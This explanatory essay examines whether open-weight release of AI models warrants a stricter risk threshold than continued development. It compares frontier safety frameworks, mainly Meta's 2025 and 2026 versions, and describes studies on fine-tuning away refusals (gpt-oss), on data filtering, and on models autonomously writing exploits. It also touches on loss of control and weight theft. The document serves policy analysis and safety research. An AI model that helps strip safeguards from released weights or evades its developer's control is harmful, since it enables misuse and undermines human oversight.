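# Whether the irreversibility of releasing model weights justifies a lower bar than continued development

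## Two thresholds, and what a lower bar means

A company that has trained an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model must decide whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and whether to keep developing it. Several developers have written policies that set a risk limit for each decision. Some set a lower limit for publication, so they withhold the weights at one level of assessed risk and halt development only at a higher one. The usual defence is that nobody can take back published weights, while a company can pause training and resume it later. Whether this defence works depends on technical facts about copying and theft, the economics of waiting, and how companies behave under competition.

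### Weights and who controls them

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively small amount of software that runs them. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers against examples. The weights capture what the model has learned, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). That money goes into producing the weights, which anyone who has the finished file can copy for almost nothing.

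In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. A person with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on new examples, to add a skill or remove the safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests. People often call such models open source, but most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private, and Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions to its Llama models.

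*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Because there are levels between the two extremes, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. The distinction that matters most for what a developer can reverse, though, is whether the weights stay with the developer. A held model is one whose weights do, whether or not staff or customers can use it. Held models therefore include both a chatbot with millions of users and a prototype that a dozen researchers have seen.

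| State of the model | Who can use it | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held, for internal use | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer |
| Held, but served through an interface | Customers, on the developer's terms | The developer, and customers only through a fine-tuning service if it offers one | The developer, by closing accounts or switching the model off |
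| Open-weight release | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware and some data | Nobody, once copies have spread |

When a developer serves a model through an interface, customers send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back without receiving the weights. Shevlane calls this structured access. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, the developer can enforce its rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke access. It can also withdraw the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, quotes a promise by the developer Anthropic to "de-deploy" a model it could not adequately protect and replace it with a less capable one.

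A company that has published weights has no equivalent option. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Hosting sites can take the files down, which deters casual users, and the company can issue a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

### Why developers tie actions to risk levels

In a frontier safety framework, a developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do at each level of danger it finds. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish one, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve. Most cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. By METR's count, nine state conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

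These documents are built from if-then commitments. For example, a developer might commit to strengthening its security, access controls and monitoring if tests show that a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Companies write these commitments early partly to constrain their later decisions, because a company that has just spent a fortune on a model is badly placed to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that explicit limits on risk may help ensure that companies act on their own risk estimates, and leave them less room for motivated reasoning about which risks to accept.

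Koessler and colleagues also distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do and serves as a proxy for risk. Because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level under given safeguards, and base decisions mainly on those capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. In practice, a "level of assessed risk" is usually a verbal category such as medium,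 high or critical, which the developer assigns largely based on what the model can do.

A model's capabilities matter because of uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful task compared with existing tools. Uplift studies measure this by comparing people who attempt a task using the model with a baseline, such as people who have only the internet. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that already posed by available models and tools. A model can give large uplift over a search engine but add little marginal risk if an equally capable model is already free to download.

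OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was an early scheme with two thresholds. It allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or below. OpenAI could therefore keep developing a model rated high but could not deploy it. For biological and similar weapons, medium meant that the model gave experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. High meant that it did the same for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or that it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat.

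OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* later cut the scheme to two levels. Models at High need adequate safeguards before deployment, and models at Critical also need them during development. These rules apply equally to serving a model through an interface and to publishing it. Meta (2025) tied its tiers to release (release, do not release, stop development), and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* revised them in 2026.

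### The lower bar

The release threshold is the level of assessed risk at which a developer withholds the weights. The stop threshold is the level at which it halts further development, including training and work that makes a finished model more capable, such as connecting it to new tools. A lower bar for release means that the developer withholds the weights at a level of risk too low to halt development. The lower bar is therefore the stricter rule, whereas in ordinary speech a low bar is one that is easy to clear.

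Suppose a model gives moderate uplift in biology. It helps a science graduate who has never worked in a laboratory get through several steps of a dangerous procedure that people with only a search engine fail, but the graduate still cannot complete the procedure. ("Moderate" has its everyday meaning here. Meta used the word in 2025 as its label for models it would release.) The developer judges the model too dangerous to publish, but not dangerous enough to stop work on. Its researchers keep training the model, perhaps for months, and the company may sell access to it through a filtered interface.

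That model's risk falls in the gap, above the release threshold but below the stop threshold. A developer with a single threshold for both decisions would have to stop training any model that was too risky to publish.

### The argument for withholding sooner

Spelled out, the case for putting the release threshold below the stop threshold has four premises.

1. Nobody can undo a release of weights.
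2. A developer can pause development and resume it later.
3. Waiting brings information about how dangerous the model is.
4. A held model does little harm in the meantime.

Conclusion: a developer should bar release at a lower level of risk than the level at which it halts development.

Premises 1 and 2 contrast releasing a model's weights with continuing to develop it. Suppose a developer releases the weights and learns a month later that the model is more dangerous than the tests suggested. The developer can do almost nothing about the copies. If it had spent the month on further training instead, it could stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases its case for careful evaluation before any release on the irreversibility of release. The wording of two frameworks that METR compares suggests that development, by contrast, can resume after a halt. OpenAI undertakes to halt further development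 "until" it has specified adequate safeguards, and Microsoft undertakes to pause until methods of mitigation have caught up with the risk.

The contrast matters because of premise 3. If a developer would know no more in a year than it knows today, it would gain nothing by keeping the choice open. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known. New knowledge could come from better tests, from misuse that the developer observes on its own interface, or from techniques that get more out of the same weights. Such techniques are a particular worry with published models. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that improvements made after a release can raise a system's capabilities well beyond what the original safety evaluations revealed.

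Premise 4 limits the harm from waiting, and it has to cover several kinds of harm. Outsiders may steal the unreleased weights, employees may misuse them, and customers may get past the filters on an interface. The model itself may take harmful actions while the company is testing it or using it for its own work. Withholding the weights may also do harm. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some models might significantly hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power if their developers deploy them with closed weights.

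The conclusion concerns only the order of the thresholds. Someone could accept all four premises and put the stop threshold just above the release threshold, or far above it.

### Three things a gap can consist of

Developers can set identical thresholds for different reasons. One may accept more expected harm from development than from release, which is a difference in risk tolerance. Another may accept the same amount from both but think that a released model can cause harm in more ways, which is a difference in exposure. A third may respond to the same level of risk with different actions, depending on which safeguard has failed.

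Some arithmetic with invented numbers separates tolerance from exposure. Suppose developers score each model's uplift from 0 to 10, and suppose expected harm equals that score multiplied by an exposure factor, which is larger when there are more routes to harm. A developer reaches its limit when expected harm equals its tolerance, so:

threshold = tolerance ÷ exposure

Imagine a developer called Alder that tolerates 24 units of expected harm from any activity. It puts the exposure factor at 6 for a released model and 3 for a held one. Its release threshold is therefore 24 ÷ 6 = 4, and its stop threshold is 24 ÷ 3 = 8. Another developer, Birch, puts the factor at 3 for both, but tolerates 12 units from a release and 24 from development. Its release threshold is 12 ÷ 3 = 4, and its stop threshold is 24 ÷ 3 = 8.

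Both companies withhold a model that scores 6, and both go on training it. An outsider who sees only their thresholds cannot tell the companies apart. But Alder has a single limit on harm, so the gap between its thresholds would disappear if unreleased models turned out to be as exposed as released ones. Alder roughly follows the procedure that Koessler and colleagues recommend, in which a company sets capability limits based on the level of risk it accepts. Birch accepts twice as much expected harm from development as from publication, which needs a separate justification.

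Exposure can also differ between dangers. In its 2026 framework, Meta expects cyber and biological catastrophes to come more often from people misusing deployed models. It says loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or shut down a system, may be about as likely with a model that only the company's staff use as with a deployed one. If Meta is right, a developer could have a wide exposure gap for biological weapons and hardly any for loss of control.

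Regulators' guidance can narrow the choice between these routes. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with the development, sale or use of a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Read literally, this commitment applies the same test to all three, which leaves little room for Birch's double standard. The Code is still compatible with Alder's reasoning, because signatories also agree to consider their release strategy when they choose safeguards.

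A company can treat deployment and further development differently without setting a separate risk threshold for each. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, sets deployment safeguards and security safeguards for each capability level, according to the excerpts in METR's comparison. If it cannot achieve the deployment safeguards, it restricts deployment; if it cannot achieve the security safeguards, it pauses further development. G42 would thus keep training a model with weak filters and well-guarded weights while restricting its deployment, but would stop training a model of the same capability if its weights were poorly guarded. Microsoft, by contrast, commits to pausing both development and deployment when it meets a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

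## How Meta set the gap in 2025 and changed it in 2026

Meta has long published model weights, so it needed a rule for which models to release and which to develop without releasing. In its Frontier AI Framework of 3 February 2025, it named each risk tier after the decision that would follow. In a second version, dated 7 April 2026, it kept three tiers but changed the test for each tier and the response. By October 2026 it was citing a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

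Both versions start from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, Meta describes one or more "threat scenarios", or ways someone could bring it about, and then assesses how much a model would help someone carry them out.

| Tier | Test in 2025 | Response in 2025 | Test in 2026 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment | Stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment | Develop with mitigations |
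| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable one | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | The model gives no significant uplift | Release | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Deploy |

### The 2025 tiers

The model in the earlier example, which helps a science graduate through several but not all steps of a dangerous procedure, would probably have been rated High in 2025. Meta promised to restrict access to a High model to a core research team and to work on mitigations that would reduce its risk to moderate. Training could continue in the meantime.

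"Do not release" covered much more than weights, because Meta defined release as any way of giving people access to a model, including through a feature in its own products. Access to a High model would have been limited to a core research team, so the model could not have powered a chatbot in WhatsApp.

If a model reached Critical, Meta promised to pause development while it investigated whether other obstacles to the catastrophe remained. A threat scenario covers only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so a model might get an attacker through that part but not past an obstacle elsewhere. If Meta found such an obstacle, it would add it to the framework as a new threat scenario, run its assessments again, and could then move the model down to High. If it found none, development would stay paused until it had identified adequate mitigations.

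This procedure makes sense if the obstacle is real. It also means Meta could end a halt by amending the framework that caused it. Meta promised to bring outside experts into its threat modelling only "where relevant".

### A stop rule that depended on deployment plans

Meta's 2025 rule for stopping development required the company to find both that a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario and that Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". The second condition is odd for a rule about training, because a model in training can do harm if somebody steals it or an employee misuses it, and neither danger depends on how the company plans to deploy the finished model.

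Suppose Meta trains two identical copies of a model that would enable a novice to make a chemical weapon. It plans to publish the weights of one copy and to serve the other through a filtered interface. Users could train the refusals out of the published copy, so Meta has no adequate mitigation for that deployment and must stop developing that copy. If the filters work on the other copy, Meta can keep developing it. A thief would get the same weights from either project. Meta could lift the halt on the first copy by dropping its plan to publish it.

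One sensible reading of the rule is that companies train models in order to deploy them, so if Meta can find no safe way to deploy a model, further training only makes it more dangerous. On this reading, Meta halts development because the finished model would be unusable, which does little to address harm during development, the harm a stop threshold is normally meant to prevent.

The 2025 table also has no category for a model that uniquely enables a threat scenario but whose risk Meta can mitigate. Such a model does not meet the table's test for Critical, and it isn't High either, because a High model does not enable any scenario. In the text around the table, Meta assigns every model that uniquely enables a scenario to Critical and makes only the halt depend on mitigation. This covers the missing case but contradicts the table.

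### Whether High and Critical were really different

One could argue that no model could ever have been High. People have made biological weapons without AI, as the anthrax letters of 2001 showed. But a model that makes such an attack cheaper "uniquely enables" it for anyone who could not otherwise afford it. Almost any uplift saves time or money, so it would make a model Critical rather than High.

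Meta's wording leaves room for this argument because cost is part of what makes an outcome new. Meta limited the framework to "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could currently achieve at that scale, with that kind of attacker or for that cost using existing tools.

The argument fails if Meta fixes the budget in advance. One of its 2025 scenarios is automating whole scams for "significantly less" than black-market services cost. Suppose a scam campaign costs $100,000 on the black market, and Meta decides that "significantly less" means under $50,000. A model that cuts the cost to $80,000 gives uplift without bringing about the scenario, so it can be High. Somebody with exactly $80,000 could now run a campaign they couldn't afford before, but that isn't the scenario Meta specified. A model that cuts the cost to $40,000 would bring the scenario about.

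But Meta published no such figure. If it had privately set the line at $90,000, the model that cut the cost to $80,000 would have been a candidate for Critical. Meta acknowledged that evaluation science could not yet produce definitive numbers for uplift, and it left the final assessment to senior decision-makers. The tiers were distinct in principle, but outsiders could not have checked where the boundary between them was.

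The objection fails for one biological scenario and succeeds for another. In the first, a small group with low or moderate skill becomes able to complete complex laboratory work. A model can help such a group a good deal and still leave it unable to finish, so there is room for a High tier. In the second, a well-funded group can "meaningfully accelerate" its development of a new biological agent. The acceleration is itself the scenario, so providing significant uplift is almost the same as enabling the scenario.

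The word "uniquely" creates the opposite problem. Meta defined a model as uniquely enabling if the scenario would not occur without it. If two companies each have a model good enough for an attack, the attacker could use either one. Under a strict reading of the definition, neither model uniquely enables the attack, so both companies can keep training.

### The 2026 revision

Meta announced the new version in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark. According to the framework's change log, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". It also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the primary standard for the two upper tiers.

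The new standard is easier to meet because a model need only be a "material factor" in an outcome to substantially contribute to it, whereas it must be an "essential controlling factor" to uniquely enable it. Meta now rates a model High if deploying it could substantially contribute to an attack, and Critical if continued development alone could do so.

The 2026 change narrows the gap. In 2025 Meta would consider halting a model's development only if the model was decisive for an attack, so being very helpful was not enough. In 2026 the same degree of help can trigger either tier, and the tiers differ mainly in whether the model could do harm before deployment. Meta has moved towards the reasoning of Alder, the invented company that had one limit on harm and a gap only because released models were more exposed.

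The size of the gap depends on how exposed Meta thinks its unreleased models are. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta counts theft of the weights, use inside the company and autonomous action by the model as ways a model could reach Critical. If Meta considered any of these likely, most High models would also be Critical.

The responses have become softer, although by less than the labels suggest. Meta has dropped its explicit promise to pause development while it investigates. The 2026 table allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but does not define acceptable. Elsewhere in the document, Meta says it will continue developing a Critical model only if it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta follows that text rather than the table, the 2026 version is stricter on this point than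 the 2025 version, which required Meta only to have identified adequate mitigations.

At High, the change is largely in emphasis. In 2025 Meta already intended to bring High models down to moderate risk, and presumably would then have been willing to release them. Meta now says explicitly that it can release them once the risk has been reduced.

Meta gives an illustrative criterion for a sufficient safeguard, based on BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse requests that could support the development of biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in normal use, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around refusals. A model could therefore meet the criterion while giving unsafe answers to three in five prompts that use those methods. Meta says it may demand more where a model's capabilities or deployment raise the risk.

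The alternative test for Critical still depends on Meta's deployment plans. Meta now explains this by saying that protecting a Critical model would mean restricting access to its weights so tightly that a development team could no longer work on it. That is a good reason to halt work on a very dangerous model, but it does not explain why the plans should matter, because the weights need the same protection whether Meta plans to publish them or put them behind an interface.

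Neither table has a separate tier for open weights, but Meta's 2026 tests treat them differently. If Meta plans to serve a model through an interface, it assumes attackers who can send requests and try to trick the model. If it plans to publish the weights, it also assumes attackers who can retrain the model. The same model could therefore be safe enough to serve but too dangerous to publish. This amounts to a lower bar for open-weight release, and here it makes sense for the bar to depend on deployment plans, because the decision is about deployment.

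### One model under both versions

Suppose Meta trains a model that can guide a science graduate through an entire dangerous procedure that the graduate could not complete with any existing tool. Under Meta's 2025 rules, this model uniquely enables a threat scenario. Meta has to stop development if it wants to publish the weights, but if it wants to offer a filtered chatbot, it pauses to work on the filters and can resume once it judges that they reduce the risk enough.

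Under Meta's 2026 rules, the model is rated at least High. Meta can offer the chatbot if the filters pass its tests, but it can publish the weights only if the safeguards withstand retraining. The rating rises to Critical if theft or internal use of the model could substantially contribute to an attack, or if Meta insists on a form of deployment that it cannot make safe. Meta can continue developing even a Critical model with validated safeguards.

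Suppose a weaker model helps the graduate through several steps, but the graduate then fails. Under the 2025 rules, that model would be High, and Meta would have no reason to stop training, no matter how secure the company was. Under the 2026 rules, it would probably be High as well, since help with several steps could easily be a material factor. But if a thief could take the weights and use them to fill a gap in a group's expertise, the model might also be Critical, in which case Meta would need safeguards before continuing.

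Finally, suppose a competitor publishes a model as good as the stronger one. Under the 2025 definition, Meta could then release its model, because it would no longer uniquely enable the attack and would provide almost no uplift over existing tools. The 2026 text is less clear. Meta changed "net new" to mean that nobody could achieve the outcome with existing tools and *without* general-purpose AI, so the competitor's model no longer takes the outcome outside the framework. But the framework still defines uplift studies as comparisons with people who have existing AI models, and those studies would show little uplift. The change log doesn't list the new baseline among the key changes, although the baseline could determine whether Meta can publish a dangerous model once somebody else has published a similar one.

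### Meta's stated reasons

In the main text of both versions, Meta uses the word "irreversible" for the effects of a catastrophe, not for the publication of weights. Nor does it argue there that it should withhold weights sooner because it could never get them back. In 2025, Meta said its approach aimed to prevent catastrophic risk "without unduly hindering innovation".

The 2025 High tier would also be a strange way to address a worry about permanence. Meta can withdraw a chatbot from WhatsApp, so a rule based only on what Meta can undo would have barred open-weight release and allowed the chatbot. The 2026 tests come closer because they cover what outsiders can do to published weights, but Meta's stated concern there is that people can modify the model, rather than that release is permanent.

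The argument from irreversibility is therefore a defence that others can make on Meta's behalf. It might justify the gap, but Meta's frameworks are not evidence that the company set the gap for that reason.

### What Meta published and what it kept

Meta used the revised tiers immediately. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* concluded that the model's chemical and biological capabilities were likely High before safeguards. Meta added several layers of mitigation and released Muse Spark as the model behind its assistant, Meta AI, but did not release the weights.

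Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* explains that the High threshold depends on a model's capabilities. The risk that remains after safeguards depends on where the model runs. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* accordingly rates a variant of Muse Spark moderate or lower "when deployed within Meta AI". That rating would not automatically apply to a copy on somebody else's computer.

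Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC* reports that Glimmer can run on a laptop and that Meta trained it on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had not yet released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but promised to do so in the following weeks.

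*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September and would not say whether it would publish the weights. On 12 October, Meta announced a more capable model in *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026). Three days later, it published Muse Spark Open, an open-weight version of Muse Spark.

Muse Wonder looks like a model in the gap. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta could not rule out that the model was High for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but rated the remaining risk moderate or lower with protections in place. Customers can use it through an interface and Muse Code, Meta's coding product, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026). Development continues. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's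 chief executive, said the company was "already working on the next step up".

The risk rating would be a reason to withhold Muse Wonder's weights, but Meta also has an obvious commercial reason. The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026) notes that Meta will sell the best versions directly to businesses, in competition with Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta would find it harder to charge for a model that customers could download from a competitor's cloud service. Either reason alone could explain the decision.

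Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta says that it gave the model extra safety training and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", but the announcement does not name a risk tier.

The original Muse Spark was probably High risk before safeguards. Under the April framework, Meta could have published a later version's weights if it found that version to be only Moderate risk before safeguards, or if it showed that the safeguards withstood retraining. Extra safety training alone would not have been enough, because users can retrain the model. However, Meta assessed Muse Spark Open under the newer Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which may set a different test.

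Releasing Muse Spark Open may in any case have added little risk. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that it is the strongest American open-weight model but still trails the best Chinese ones. He counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would be ahead of the best Western ones without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection. If the Chinese models are equally capable in biology, an attacker gains little from Meta's. But Lambert compares general performance, and a model that trails overall can still be ahead at a particular dangerous task.

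Meta also has a positive case for publishing. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that safety depends on a balance of power, and that it is a mistake to treat extreme concentration of power as the only safe path. He also proposes changing who approves models. Under the April framework, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves a deployment. According to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*, a Greek guide to the essay, Meta's board will now decide whether new models meet safety criteria that it has approved.

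### Developers that keep their weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have less need for a separate rule on open weights because they have largely kept the weights of their leading models private. OpenAI's High and Critical tiers are the closest to Meta's 2026 version. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie stronger safeguards to capability levels, but without Meta's 2025 sequence of release, do not release and stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared standards for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Such a threshold would restrict development whether or not the developer intended to publish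 the weights.

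## What cannot be undone after weights are released

The argument for a lower bar starts from the true premise that nobody can undo a release of weights. The developer gives up several kinds of control at once, though some matter more than others. The resulting harm also depends on things the developer doesn't decide, such as how quickly software makers fix their products and what other companies have already published.

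### The controls a developer gives up

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the US Commerce Department told it that it needed a licence to export them to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world. If it had published the weights, it could not have switched off the copies people had already downloaded, because a downloaded model has no "kill switch" (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

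The developer can also no longer ban accounts or monitor use, so it loses its best source of evidence about whether the release was a mistake. It will probably hear about misuse from victims or the police, if it hears at all. Patches lose much of their value because someone using the old version to write malware has no reason to install a corrected one.

Some users want a model that its developer no longer controls. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, believes open weights pose "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI also lists a benefit, which is that users can rely on a model the provider cannot change or shut down. A business that had built a product on Fable 5 would probably have wanted such a copy in June.

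When a developer releases a model's weights, it loses the most control over safeguards. The Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring normally run as separate software around a model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The effects of the training are in the weights, but further training can reverse them.

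### What malicious training added to gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, it tried to measure how much an attacker could gain by retraining the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did the retraining themselves. They assumed an attacker who could not have built such a model from scratch, but who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing time. They first trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, then used OpenAI's most effective training methods and specialist data to make it as capable as they could in biology and cyberattacks.

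Removing the refusals was easy. The model refused almost no unsafe prompts afterwards, and it could still do as well on general benchmarks.

Adding dangerous skills was harder. OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below High in both biology and cybersecurity. On four internal biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the rest. On four further tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, when R1 could browse the web. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

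Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. If anything, the comparison overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not maliciously train the rival open-weight models, and an attacker could presumably have improved those too. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the results set an upper limit only on what people could do with the methods and budget of mid-2025.

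The study also shows OpenAI applying a lower bar to released weights. At the time, OpenAI was serving another model, ChatGPT Agent, that it treated as High in biology and chemistry. Its rules allowed this if the model had adequate safeguards. Users could train the safeguards out of gpt-oss, so the main reassurance OpenAI could offer was that the model would stay below High even in an attacker's hands.

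### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Because safety training is so easy to remove, a developer might try to ensure that its model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents with a keyword list, and in one version a small AI classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

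The filtered models scored poorly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge into them, and the filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Attackers needed at most several hundred steps to undo earlier defences, which developers add after the main training.

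However, a model can still use information it never learned if somebody supplies it, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents. The models were also tiny by current standards, about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3's base model, which has 700 billion parameters according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). A model that large might be able to use the remaining data to work out some of what a filter had removed.

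Wallace and colleagues had a less encouraging result with a bigger model. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training roughly in half, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without the same cut to its training data. This result is compatible with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly all of the relevant documents rather than half, but it suggests that filtering has to be thorough to achieve anything.

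Filtering training data is also likely to work better for biology than for cybersecurity. A developer can leave a good deal of virology out of a coding assistant's data without ruining the assistant, but a model that can find and repair software flaws has already learned much of what it needs to exploit them.

If thorough filtering worked in large models, it would weaken the case for withholding their weights. The developer still couldn't recall the weights after release, but it would have less reason to want to.

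### How the risk can grow after release

Any test before release measures what people can do with a model at the time, and that can change quickly. Xu reports in *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 through extensive further training of the base model of GLM-5.2, its open-weight model of June 2026. GLM-5.2 completed none of the 100 tasks that Anthropic uses to test whether a model can take full control of a running program, while GLM-5.3 completed four.

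Z.ai did this work with its own data and expertise, and few criminals could have done the same. But a government or a well-funded company could have started from the June weights, and Z.ai could not have stopped it.

In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues did not expect extra training to produce dramatic gains in general ability, because gpt-oss had already been trained so heavily. A year later, though, Z.ai got a large gain from a base model it had already trained and published once. Z.ai may have added far more training, or started from a model with more room to improve. A developer can't be sure before a release whether its own model will resemble gpt-oss or Z.ai's model.

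Meta's April 2026 framework addresses part of the problem. Meta commits to further training any model whose weights it is considering publishing in the dangerous subject, to estimate an upper bound on what the model could do, and to testing whether its safeguards withstand retraining. Meta also tries to account for tools and supporting software "in the current ecosystem" that could enhance the model.

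The word "current" is a serious limit, because better agent software or a new training method in 2028 will work on weights that Meta published in 2026. Meta also promises to update its published risk report promptly if a change in circumstances materially alters its assessment. It could tighten the safeguards on a hosted model the same day, but if it had already published the weights, it could only warn people about the risk.

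A release decision therefore has to account for future uses as well as present ones, which a developer can do by leaving a margin below its usual threshold. Suppose Alder, the invented company that withholds a model at an uplift score of 4, thinks that better tools could raise a published model's score by 25% over the model's useful life. It should then withhold at 3.2, because 3.2 × 1.25 = 4. A hosted model needs a smaller margin because Alder can test it again next year and withdraw it if the score has risen.

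### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in September, compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) on its own.

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview had similar results on two tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, in a test on the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily account for the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3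 scored 4% and Mythos 6% on Anthropic's set of 100 tasks, while two other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero.

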